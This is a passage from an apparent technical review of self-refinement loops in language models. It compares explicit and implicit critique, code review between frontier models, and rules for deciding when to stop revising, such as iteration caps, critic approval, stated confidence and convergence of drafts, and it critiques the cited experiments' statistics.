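| Questions and prompt | Free answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| DisambiguationQA, plain | 21.3 → 21.7 | 36.5 → 38.2 |
| DisambiguationQA, step by step | 20.3 → 22.6 | 35.7 → 34.3 |
| TinyTruthfulQA, plain | 73.3 → 72.6 | 57.5 → 61.9 |
| TinyTruthfulQA, step by step | 74.7 → 72.5 | 54.6 → 59.8 |

Rahmani and colleagues' averages hardly support their description of free answers as improving quickly in the first round or two and then drifting, and of multiple-choice answers as stable and slow to improve. On TinyTruthfulQA with the plain prompt, scores for free answers fell by almost two points in the first round. The only gains above 2.5 points are on multiple choice, and even those are modest given about 100 questions per dataset.

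The format alone doesn't seem to determine whether revision helps. The model has little to check its answer against in either dataset, and Stav and colleagues' models gained only a point on their version of DisambiguationQA. Repeating this experiment with satisfiability or arithmetic problems would be more informative, because a list of options would then make it easier for the model to check its answer by substituting each option into the problem.

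### Code review with frontier models

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested two recent models on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a program, then either the same model or the other reviewed it and submitted a final version. The reviewer couldn't run the code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed the hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | GPT-5.5 reviews | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews |
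|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 gained almost 13 points by reviewing its own work. It fixed 21 of its 33 failing programs and broke six of the 83 that worked. Claude fixed three of its own programs and broke three. So revision can still help a frontier model considerably, even on a task where checking is hard. The reviewer has to predict how a program will behave on tests it can't see, just by reading the code.

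The final score depends more on which model reviews the draft than on which model writes it. It is 83–85% when GPT-5.5 reviews and 90–91% when Claude does, whichever model wrote the draft. The reviewers seem to have solved the problem again, using the draft as a starting point. If they had only looked for errors and left good programs alone, GPT-5.5 could hardly have lowered Claude's score by nearly nine points.

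Time may also have been a factor. GPT-5.5 took 38.5 seconds on average to write a program, and 67.9 seconds with its own review. Claude took 86.2 seconds for its first draft. GPT-5.5's review may have given it extra time that Claude had already used on its first draft.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, argue that revision is never more than solving the problem again. They gave people and models the same three tasks and let them revise once. On multiple-choice maths questions, the scores of five models changed by at most 1.4 points, while the human average rose from 83% to 88%. On open-ended questions about the timing of events, the models' scores changed by at most 1.6 points, some up and some down, while the human average rose from 38.2% to 40.0%. The third task was to predict a film reviewer's rating, from 1 to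 10, using the text of the review. Squared error increased for all five models, by 5% to 29%, while people became more accurate. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, did not benefit from revision either.

The film ratings fit the usual explanation well. No rule determines whether a review means a seven or an eight, so the model has nothing to check its rating against. The maths questions fit less well, because a model could check each option by substituting it into the problem, although the prompt didn't tell it to.

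Tao and colleagues offer a more general explanation for the failures. They argue that without outside information, a model can't become less uncertain about the right answer by rereading its own. This is wrong as a general claim, because a satisfiability formula contains everything needed to determine whether an answer is right. The model lacks only computation, and a second pass provides more of it. The gains on satisfiability and Blocksworld contradict the theory. It is more plausible for film ratings, where the text doesn't determine the answer.

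The opposite failure occurs when a model could recognise a good answer but can't find one. Rebus puzzles, in which pictures or symbols stand for a phrase, are probably like this, because the solution is usually obvious once somebody says it. *AhaPro* (2026) tracked how models revise their answers while solving such puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash started with a wrong answer on 99 puzzles and corrected three. On 68 puzzles that two Qwen models both got wrong at first, Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected four and the stronger Qwen 3.8 Max corrected ten. The models made these changes within a single response, without being asked to revise, so a prompted loop might do better. But Mystery Blocksworld shows the same limit even with a perfect critic.

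The usual explanation therefore needs two additions. The model must actually perform the check it is capable of, which on Blocksworld took explicit instructions. It must also be able to produce a better answer after detecting an error in the old one. Even with these additions, the explanation doesn't account for GPT-5.5's gains on code, because a model can also improve by working through a hard problem a second time, without any reliable check. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give the model the same time and instructions for a fresh attempt, without its earlier answer. If the fresh attempt did equally well, the gains would not be due to checking.

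## Does it matter whether the critique is written out?

On maths problems, a model that writes out a critique before revising seems to score a point or two higher than one that revises without writing a critique. But in the best available experiment, the model that wrote a critique also got more tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so the result can't show whether the critique helped or whether any extra computation would have done as well.

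### The two forms

Let $x$ be the question, $y_t$ the answer after $t$ revisions and $\mathcal{M}$ the model. In an explicit round, the model samples a critique $c_t$ from the question and the answer, then samples a revision from all three:

$$c_t \sim \mathcal{M}(\cdot \mid x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{M}(\cdot \mid x, y_t, c_t).$$

In an implicit round, it samples the revision from the question and the answer alone:

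$$y_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{M}(\cdot \mid x, y_t).$$

Each step also has its own instruction, which the formulas leave out. In an implicit round on the Valerie problem, the prompt would contain the model's answer of $30,000, followed immediately by a request for a better one.

Other papers use different names. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, call the implicit form "sequential refinement" and treat a written error analysis as an optional extra step. (Lovish Madaan led this work, and Aman Madaan led Self-Refine.)

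When the same model writes both texts, the explicit form still gives each possible revision a probability that depends only on the question and the previous answer. One has to add up over all the critiques the model might have written:

$$P(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_t) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x, y_t)\, P(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_t, c).$$

The critique can't add any fact about the problem that wasn't already in the question, the answer or the model, but writing it out can still change the result. Writing gives the model room to work out intermediate results, as a chain of thought does. It also ties the revision to one diagnosis, which helps or hurts depending on whether the diagnosis is right.

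### Cases on the boundary

The definitions depend on whether a separate critique enters the prompt for the revision, not on whether the model criticises its answer at all. This makes some cases awkward to classify.

A reasoning model that is given its old answer and asked to improve it may write pages of objections in its hidden reasoning before it gives a new answer. Formally this is an implicit revision, because the model received no critique. The computation is closer to explicit revision, since the model writes the objections down and builds on them. But the loop has no access to the objections, so it can't use them to decide when to stop. If it passes on only the visible answer, the next round starts without them.

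*Double-Checker* (2025) describes a specially trained reasoning model that writes out this kind of criticism. After the model answers the question, the software keeps only the final summary and discards the long reasoning, so that each round stays short enough for the model to read. The model then writes a critique of the summary, including a verdict on whether the answer is correct, and refines the solution. The loop ends when the model judges the answer correct or reaches the iteration cap.

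Comparing written and unwritten critique in a reasoning model mostly tests whether putting the critique in a separate text helps. With an older model that answers straight away, the comparison also tests whether writing any criticism helps.

A bare "Are you sure?" also leads to an implicit revision, even if the model replies that its third step was wrong and then corrects it, because the fault and the new answer arrive in one reply with no separate critique. But the distinction is small here, since a model that writes a critique and then an answer in one reply samples from the same distribution as it would in two calls, provided the second call adds no new instruction. In practice the two differ because the second call nearly always adds one. The source of the question also matters. If a script sends "Are you sure?" after every answer, the question gives no information about whether the answer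 is right, but a teacher who asks it only after mistakes is giving outside feedback.

A critique that consists only of the word "wrong" doesn't name the fault, so the model still has to find it while revising. Counting this as a full written critique would be misleading. If the word comes from an answer key, it is also outside feedback.

### RCI's division of labour

Kim and colleagues developed RCI for an agent that uses both written and unwritten critique. They tested the agent on MiniWoB++, a collection of small simulated web tasks such as ticking boxes or replying to an email. The agent works from a page's HTML.

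The model first writes a step-by-step plan, and the plan gets an explicit critique. One pass was enough for most tasks.

The model revises individual actions implicitly. It proposes the next action from the plan, then completes a second prompt that begins "Considering the output on the webpage, the specific instruction should be". If the plan calls for a click on Bob's email, this step should turn that into a click on a particular element of the page. A last step rewrites any action the software can't execute, with a limit of three attempts.

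This division makes sense. A plan can go wrong in many ways, so it may be worth asking what the problem is. With an action, the designer already knows that the revision has to match the page and the required format, so the prompt can include that requirement. The prompt for the last step begins with a statement that the action does not match the permitted patterns. The model writes no critique, but it is given a specific fault that the software has detected.

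Implicit revision could fix an action or spoil it. In one task, the agent had to reply to an email with the text "Vel id at." The proposed action left out the full stop, and the revision restored it. In another, the agent had to click the button labelled "x" in a dialog box. The revision changed the correct action to clicking "OK", and Kim and colleagues dropped the revision step for that task. Because the model wrote no critique, the printed record contains no reason for the change.

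With two or three demonstrations per task in the prompt, the RCI agent's average success rate on 55 tasks was 41% higher than that of WebN-T5-3B, a language model fine-tuned on 12,000 demonstrations. It was also 6% higher than that of CC-Net, a system trained on 2.4 million demonstrations and by trial and error, when CC-Net did not have its fixed list of texts to type. With the list, CC-Net did better than the RCI agent.

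Kim and colleagues also removed each stage in turn and found that all three contributed about equally to overall success. On the simpler tasks, success fell by 60% without the step that fixes the format. But they tested the planning stage by removing the whole plan, so the result doesn't show how much the critique of the plan contributed. They also didn't try an implicit revision of the plan or an explicit critique of the actions.

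They never compared the two forms on the reasoning benchmarks either. They used only the explicit form there, as in the Valerie problem. Readers can miss this because the paper describes the loop on reasoning tasks as using "implicit feedback", which seems to mean a general request to find problems, with no hint about what they are.

### With and without the critique on mathematics

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, come closer to a direct comparison. Their method starts with eight independent solutions and puts each through four rounds. In every round, the model continues or rewrites its solution, criticises it, and then writes a corrected version from the solution and the critique. The method then takes a majority vote among the eight final answers.

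In the comparison condition, the model wrote its correction from the solution alone, without a critique. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for two small open models.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with | Qwen2.5-1.5B, without | Qwen2.5-1.5B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
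| AMC | 65.0 | 67.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.9 | 47.2 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| MATH500 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 55.6 | 58.0 |

AIME and AMC are American school competitions, OlympiadBench has harder competition problems, and MATH500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

The critique raised nine of the ten scores and left the other unchanged. This consistency is the best evidence that the critique had an effect, because most of the individual gains are tiny. Each AIME set has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, and the rise from zero to 6.7% is two more correct answers. Each AMC question is worth 2.5 points, so the gains there are one and two correct answers.

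With the critique, the larger model answered six more MATH500 problems correctly, and the smaller one twelve more. Whether the gain of twelve is convincing depends on how many answers differed between the two runs. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if 21 problems went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong, but a likely one if the split was 56 to 44. Bilal and colleagues report only the totals, and at the temperature they used (0.7), even two runs of the same procedure would differ on some problems.

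The version with the critique also uses more compute. Without the critique, each problem takes eight first attempts and 64 later calls, 72 in all. The critique adds 32 calls, for a total of 104, and makes the correction prompts longer. Bilal and colleagues conclude that the critique provides useful feedback and doesn't merely add tokens, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra tokens. To do that, they would have needed to give the version without the critique another 32 calls, or longer ones.

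Even without the critique, the model rewrites each solution twice per round, once to continue it and once to correct it. So the comparison is between implicit revision alone and implicit revision with some explicit critique. Most of the method's benefit came from the rewriting. On MATH500, the smaller model scored 29.4% with a vote among eight unrevised answers and 55.6% with rewriting, and the critique added another 2.4 points.

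The vote may also hide some harm. Bilal and colleagues followed single solutions through the critique and correction steps and found that the net effect was negative for some models in some rounds. In a vote, seven sound solutions can outweigh a spoiled one. A user who runs a single loop has no other solutions to outweigh a spoiled one, so the gains in the table may not carry over.

### Specific, generic and absent feedback

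Madaan and colleagues varied the critique in Self-Refine. In one version, the model gave specific feedback, such as advice to avoid repeated calculations in a loop. In another, it gave generic feedback, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code". In a third, it could keep revising but received no feedback.

| Task | Specific | Generic | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
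| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

The first row gives the percentage of programs the model sped up, which was 23.9% for its first drafts. Revision without feedback added 0.9 points, generic feedback another 1.2, and specific feedback another 1.5, for a total gain of 3.6 points. Scores on the other two tasks are based on judgements of which text is better, so they aren't rates of correct answers.

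Generic feedback doesn't identify a specific fault in the answer. A fixed instruction to make the code faster would serve the same purpose, so this version is closer to implicit revision with a clear goal. The score of zero for sentiment reversal suggests that without feedback the model may no longer have been following the original task. If so, much of the difference between the last two columns could come from restating the task, which needs no critique.

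The model generated all of this feedback itself while the loop was running, but the prompts included human-written examples of good feedback, which may have taught it something about the task as well as about criticism. The experiment didn't include mathematics, where Self-Refine had gained almost nothing.

### Reasons, labels and supplied answers

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from written reasons, but the critiques drew on outside information. Before presenting a training method called Critique-GRPO, the paper tests how well models can revise answers to problems they persistently fail.

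The researchers took models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. They had each model attempt about 4,000 training problems four times and kept the problems on which all four attempts failed. The model then revised its wrong answers with one of three kinds of feedback:

- a statement that the solution was incorrect;
- the same statement with the true answer, for instance 7/25;
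- a step-by-step critique by GPT-4o.

| Model | "Incorrect" only | With the true answer | Reasoned critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2.1% | 2.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 3.6% | 3.9% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model | 3.3% | 3.7% | 10.6% |

The figures are the shares of revisions that were correct. GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only 50–66% of the wrong answers, so the last column may cover a somewhat easier set.

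These results provide little evidence about a model that criticises itself. The critic was GPT-4o, a different and probably more knowledgeable model, and its critiques could contain the solution. The printed critique, of a solution to a problem about a sphere inside a cone, goes through the student's steps, then sets out the correct approach and ends with the correct value, 7/25. A model could follow that approach without identifying its own mistake.

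In the middle column, the models succeeded about 2–4% of the time, no more often than when they had only the word "incorrect". This is strange because a program checked only the final answer, so a model could have passed by copying the true answer from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues infer that an answer without an explanation gives little guidance. It seems at least as likely that the models mostly ignored the short notes and repeated their earlier reasoning. If so, the long critiques may have worked better partly because they were harder to ignore. The comparison doesn't include a fresh attempt with no feedback, which might also have succeeded 2% of the time.

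The differences were smaller when Zhang and colleagues used the feedback in training. Over eight benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 42.7% after the better of two standard training methods. Critique-GRPO raised the average to 44.6% using the bare label, 45.3% using the true answer, and 47.1% using reasoned critiques of about 680 tokens. Critiques three times as long gave 46.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that important points are harder to pick out of a longer text, but a difference of about one point could also be chance.

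### What a written critique offers, and what it costs

The main attraction is that the critique can name a fault, and the value of that depends on how often it names the right one. Suppose an answer is wrong. Let $q$ be the chance that the critique identifies the real fault, $r_1$ the chance of a repair when it does, and $r_0$ the chance of a repair when it doesn't. The fix rate with a written critique is then

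$$f = q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_0 .$$

If implicit revision repairs a share $r$ of wrong answers, and a correct diagnosis helps ($r_1 > r_0$), writing the critique raises the fix rate only when

$$q > \frac{r - r_0}{r_1 - r_0} .$$

With made-up values of 70% for $r_1$, 10% for $r_0$ and 30% for $r$, the critique has to be right more than a third of the time to help. If a bad critique were no worse than none, $r_0$ would equal $r$ and any correct diagnosis would be a gain.

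Bad critiques do seem to mislead the model. Madaan and colleagues read 70 cases from code optimisation and mathematics, half of them failures. In 33% of the failures, the feedback misidentified where the error was, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6%. But the feedback was also partly wrong in 33% of the successes, so a revision can sometimes succeed despite flawed feedback.

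Asking a model to find problems can also lead it to report ones that don't exist, so it may spoil more correct answers even as it fixes more wrong ones. In early 2025, *RealCritic*, a benchmark that scores critiques by the corrections they lead to, tested several models on criticising their own answers. Only OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, improved overall.

A written critique can also contain a verdict, which lets a loop such as Self-Refine or Double-Checker stop revising once the model approves its answer. Implicit revision produces no verdict, although the model may return the same answer. The verdict doesn't need reasons, so a developer who wants only a signal to stop could ask for a single word and save the tokens a full critique would use.

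The third benefit is a record that people can read, though it may not explain the revision. Bilal and colleagues print one attempt at a geometry problem in full. In triangle ABC, sides AB and BC are equal, and the model gives the correct answer, 28°, from the start. In the second round it reaches 28° again through a faulty argument about exterior angles. In its critique, the model objects that the solution neglects a right angle at A, which the problem doesn't contain, and proposes the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make the angle −34°.

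The revision ignores the equation and gets 28° another way. It treats the angles at B and C as equal, but in a triangle with AB = BC the equal angles are at A and C. Bilal and colleagues present this as a success in which the critique correctly identified the misuse of exterior angles, but the critique doesn't mention exterior angles. A reader who trusted the record would misunderstand what was wrong and how the model fixed it, and every version would count as correct if scored on its final answer.

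The record is still useful for spotting a critic that invents faults. It is weaker evidence of why an answer changed.

As for cost, the model has to write the critique and then read it again. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* counts the total budget as all the tokens that go into and come out of every call:

$$B_{\text{total}} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} (\text{in}_c + \text{out}_c),$$

where $c$ now numbers the calls. Take a question of 100 tokens, answers of 300 and a critique of 200, and leave out the instructions. An implicit round reads 400 tokens and writes 300, for a total of 700. An explicit round reads 400 and writes 200, then reads 600 and writes 300, for a total of 1,500. So a critique shorter than the answer more than doubles the cost of the round.

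Good guidance on what to reconsider may save tokens by shortening the revision. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that gives the model a "consensus packet" to direct its revision towards alternative reasoning. The method used about 17–28% fewer tokens than open-ended self-refinement at the same accuracy. But the packet isn't a critique the model wrote after rereading one answer, so the saving may not apply to ordinary critique-and-revise loops.

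The content of the critique probably matters more than its presence, as Bohnet and colleagues found when they varied only the critic's instructions on Blocksworld. Writing the critique out is most likely to help when the critic has to track intermediate results, such as the position of each block. It helps less when the critic can only judge whether an answer seems plausible.

### The experiment still missing

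A fair test would keep the model, the first answers, the stopping rule and the number of tokens the same, and change only whether the model has a written critique to work from when it revises. None of the comparisons above meets all of these conditions.

A study of program repair shows how to control for the mere presence of extra text. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) used three small code models and 290 cases in which none of a model's eight stored programs had passed the visible tests. Each method then had four more attempts per case. A case counted as solved if one program passed both the visible tests and a hidden set.

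| What the model received besides the task | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Its failing program | 8 |
| Its failing program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failing program and facts from running the tests | 26 |
| Nothing, so that it started afresh | 26 |

The generic bullet points served as a placebo, with the same layout and number of points as the factual feedback but no facts about the failure. The large difference in results between the two suggests that the models used the content, although the result was reversed in a small separate sample. The facts came from running the program, so the study doesn't show how well a self-written critique would work. İşcan matched the amount of output allowed but not the length of the prompts.

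For reasoning problems, an experimenter could have the model write a critique with a verdict in every condition and vary what it sees when it revises: the full critique, only the verdict, or a critique of the same length from an unrelated problem. The verdict would end the loop in the same way in each condition. A further condition would leave out the reasons and let the model use the saved tokens for a longer implicit revision. This condition matters most to a developer with a fixed budget because it would show whether a separate critique is better than more thinking. The results should give the fix rate and the break rate separately, since a critique could raise both.

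The test would have to be large. If two conditions differed on 10% of questions, the test would need about 1,350 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.4 points, the size of the larger MATH500 result. Detecting the smaller gain of 1.2 points would take about 5,400.

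## When should the loop stop if nothing outside the model can judge the answer?

A loop should run another round only when the expected improvement is worth the extra computation. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) turns this principle into a stopping rule, but it requires an outside verifier to score each answer. Without one, a stopping rule can use only the model's critiques, its successive answers and any confidence it states. Such rules can save a good deal of computation, but they are much less useful for judging whether the answer is right.

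The fix rate $f$ and break rate $b$ show what such a rule has to estimate. Let $p$ be the chance that the current answer is right, $V$ the value of a right answer and $c$ the cost of a round. Another round is worth running if

$$V\,[(1-p)f - pb] > c, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p < \frac{f - c/V}{f+b} .$$

If $f$ is 30%, $b$ is 5%, and a round costs 2% of the value of a right answer, the loop should revise an answer only when $p$, its chance of being right, is below 80%. The formula covers only the next round and leaves out anything that later rounds might add. An iteration cap does not depend on $p$, while the other rules are attempts to estimate it from what the model has written.

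### A fixed number of rounds

A cap stops the loop after the same number of rounds for every question, and someone has to choose that number. In *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023) tested the RCI web agent with zero to two explicit rounds on its plan and one to four implicit rounds on each action, 12 combinations in all. The first three columns of results below show success rates with three implicit rounds.

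| Task | No explicit round | One | Two | Best of all 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click a button | 100% | 87% | 87% | 100% |
| Tick checkboxes | 87% | 97% | 94% | 100% |
| Close a dialog | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Click a link | 98% | 89% | 91% | 99% |
| Choose an option | 79% | 56% | 73% | 87% |
| Select from a scrolling list | 84% | 78% | 85% | 86% |

The usual recommendation for this agent was one explicit and three implicit rounds. That setting averages 84.5% on these six tasks, compared with 92.3% for no explicit rounds and one implicit round. Only the checkbox task clearly gained from a critique of the plan. Most of the tasks are simple, so their plans probably had few faults, and the recommended setting may have suited longer tasks better.

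Furuta and colleagues conclude that the two numbers might need adjusting for each task. A developer can only adjust them using tasks with known outcomes, so they have to collect outside information before the loop goes into use. Even a well-chosen cap sets the same limit for easy and hard questions of the same type.

### The critic's approval

The obvious alternative is to stop when the critic has no objection. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule with deepseek-v4-flash on 100 questions from Big-Bench Hard, the predecessor of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. After each answer, the model examines its work and either replies CONFIRMED, which ends the loop, or proposes a revision. The tests used caps of two, three and four generations.

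A reply of CONFIRMED ended the loop on 82–88% of the questions. The loop averaged about 2.1 generations whether the cap was three or four. Accuracy was 74% for the first answer alone and 73–74% with the loop. The rule therefore saves many calls compared with always running to the cap, but it still takes about twice as many as direct answering. Token use increases less because an approval is short. In one comparison, the loop used 1,061 tokens per question and a single answer used 892.

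In a larger run of 500 questions, Yu and colleagues compared the critic's first verdict with the correctness of the first answer.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critic replied CONFIRMED | 68% | 16% |
| Critic proposed a revision | 6% | 10% |

The critic's verdict was correct in 78% of cases, which is the reason given for calling the signal calibrated. But a critic that approved everything would have been correct 74% of the time, because 74% of the answers were right. The actual critic approved 62% of the wrong answers, and its approval raised the chance that an answer was right only from 74% to 81%.

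An objection was more informative, since only 6 of every 16 answers the critic objected to were right. This is why stopping at CONFIRMED can still be better than always running to a cap. When the same loop ignored CONFIRMED and always ran to three generations, it scored 71.2% on Big-Bench Hard, compared with 74.0% when it stopped at CONFIRMED, and it scored slightly lower on GSM8K and MATH. With 500 questions, these differences could be due to chance, but stopping at CONFIRMED scored higher on all three benchmarks and used fewer generations.

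Other critics also accept too many wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. An exception it cites, a model trained to score maths answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

A developer can make the critic's approval harder to get. In *ATLAS*, Qin, Cao and Xie (2026) ran Self-Refine with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that the critic accepted the first draft on most questions. They then gave the critic a more sceptical prompt and told it not to approve any draft before the third.

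| Benchmark | Questions | First answer | Approval at any time | Approval from the third draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified | 100 | 48.0% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 77.1% | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 83.3% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| BabyVision | 388 | 19.6% | 21.4% | 21.1% |

HLE-Verified is a corrected selection from Humanity's Last Exam, and GPQA-Diamond is the most demanding part of GPQA. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and BabyVision has visual puzzles. The stricter version answered 12 more of the 861 questions correctly, a modest gain. Qin and colleagues changed the prompt and the minimum number of drafts together, so it isn't clear which change helped.

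A strict critic can also reject correct answers. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), small models rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs when given prompts designed to catch as many errors as possible. In a loop, each of those rejections would send a correct proof back for revision.

Some critics never approve an answer, so the loop stops only when it reaches its cap on rounds. This happened on all 60 test questions in a study by Shrivastava, discussed below, which used a model with 8 billion parameters. The tendency to declare a task finished also seems to vary between models. In Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions they receive before a conversation, until they declared themselves done or reached a limit. Two Claude models declared themselves done in all 18 of their runs,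 but GPT-4o did in only one of nine. One GPT-4o run that was allowed past the usual limit reached 101 versions. Rewriting a prompt has no correct answer, so a reasoning problem might give GPT-4o a clearer reason to stop. Still, a developer who changes models should check how often the new one approves answers.

### A doubtful gain on MATH

Yu and colleagues tested their loop on 500 questions from each benchmark and report that it raised accuracy from 93.6% to 97.8% on GSM8K and from 26.2% to 40.4% on MATH. They conclude that reflection helps most where a single answer is unreliable.

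The score of 26.2% is too low to take at face value. The older models in CorrectBench averaged 75.1% on MATH with direct answers. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B also scored 31.6% on its first attempts, which suggests a problem with the set-up rather than with one model. Their software reads the final answer from a pair of tags, so it would mark a correct solution wrong if the model left out the tags or hit an output limit before reaching them. A second attempt would then give the model another chance to finish or use the right format.

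The paper doesn't give the prompts or the output limit, so the cause remains unknown. The average of 886 tokens per question is consistent with a tight limit, but also with ordinary short solutions. The paper also reports the loop's token use inconsistently, giving about 1,050 tokens per question in one comparison and 2,271 on MATH in another. The gain on GSM8K, a net 21 questions, is more believable because the first answers there scored about as high as expected. The gain on MATH shouldn't count as evidence for the loop until somebody repeats the test and counts unreadable answers separately.

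### A stated confidence

Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, a confidence score could in principle let a developer choose how high the model's confidence must be before the loop stops. Yu and colleagues asked the model to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer and stopped the loop once the score reached a threshold. They tried thresholds of 60, 70, 80 and 90.

Every confidence threshold stopped the loop at the first answer on all 100 questions. In the run with the highest threshold, the model's stated confidence was therefore at least 90% on every question, but only 77 of its answers were right. The four runs scored between 77% and 81%, and these differences are due to chance because no run included a revision. The same model had scored about 74% on the same questions in an earlier session, so small differences between stopping rules in these tests mean very little.

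The rule can still work with an overconfident model if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. For example, if right answers tended to get 98 and wrong ones 92, a threshold of 95 would separate them. Yu and colleagues didn't test any threshold between 90 and 100. The rule fails when the confidence numbers rank the answers incorrectly. In a chemistry question printed by Qin and colleagues, one attempt gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.92, and the next gave the right answer with 0.85. To find out how often this happens, a developer would need a sample of questions with known answers.

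Some systems require the critic to be confident as well as to approve the answer. *Cycle-of-Thought* (2026), a method for answering questions about tables in document images, stops when the critic replies that no further changes are needed and rates its confidence at four or more out of five, or after three iterations. The confidence requirement has little effect if the critic nearly always gives a high rating. The algorithm printed with the method omits this requirement.

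### An answer that stops changing

A loop can also stop when revision no longer changes the answer. If the answer is a number or a letter, software can simply compare the last two. Longer answers need a measure of similarity, and Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, uses embeddings. An embedding model turns each draft into a list of numbers (384 in this case), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $e_t$ is the list for draft $t$, its distance from the previous draft is

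$$d_t = 1 - \frac{e_t \cdot e_{t-1}}{\|e_t\|\,\|e_{t-1}\|} .$$

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The loop stops once the distance has been below 0.06 twice in a row, or after six drafts. Requiring two small distances in a row is called a patience window. It guards against stopping at a brief pause, which is a risk because the distances shrank on average but at every step in only about 5% of the loops.

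One of the questions was "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", to which the correct answer is no.

| Draft | Words | Distance from the previous draft | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 0.54 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 |

The change from the first draft to the second is too large to count toward stopping. The third and fourth drafts each differ from the one before by less than 0.06, so the loop stops at the fourth and saves two drafts.

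In this example, the largest distance may reflect added detail more than a changed conclusion, because it coincides with the largest relative growth in length. By the fourth draft, the model has written 162 words in reply to a yes-or-no question. In a text this long, a switch from "no" to "yes" might move the embedding very little. For reasoning problems, it would be safer to compare only the final answers. Even then, a model that makes the same mistake every time will meet the stopping condition quickly.

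Shrivastava generated six drafts for each of 60 HotpotQA questions and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts. The model had the relevant passages in its prompt, unlike in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Another copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model rated the drafts on qualities such as relevance and faithfulness to the passages, and each draft's score combines those ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

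| Rule | Average drafts | Tokens compared with six drafts | Score compared with six drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always stop at three | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when the draft settles | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Combine all signals, including the judge's score | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Choose the best draft in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

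The convergence rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a cap of three drafts saved more and scored about the same. The rule can't stop before the third draft, and about 80% of all the measured distances were below the threshold, so in practice it worked much like a cap of three or four drafts. Keeping the first draft saved even more tokens, with no measured loss of quality.

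The results may not carry over to harder tasks. Shrivastava notes that HotpotQA answers are short and that a single draft is often enough once the model has the passages. A convergence rule should be more useful where some questions need many more rounds than others, since a cap on rounds would suit such a mixture poorly. The judge's ratings are also noisy and are not the same as accuracy.

The rule that combined all the signals stopped after 2.4 drafts on average but used more than twice as many tokens as running all six drafts, because it called the judge after every draft.

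### Stopping and choosing are different decisions

Most of these rules return the last draft, which isn't always the best. In the Cypress example, the loop returned a draft that scored 0.62 although the one before it had scored 0.64. When Shrivastava picked the highest-scoring draft for each question in hindsight, the average score was 0.115 higher than for the sixth draft and 0.085 higher than for the first. None of the practical stopping rules came close to that average.

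Some of that gain is probably not real. The judge scored each draft only once, and the same scores both determined the winner and measured its quality. The highest of six noisy scores is likely to be too high. If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the highest score would still show a gain of about 0.11. Judging the chosen drafts a second time would show how much of the gain is real.

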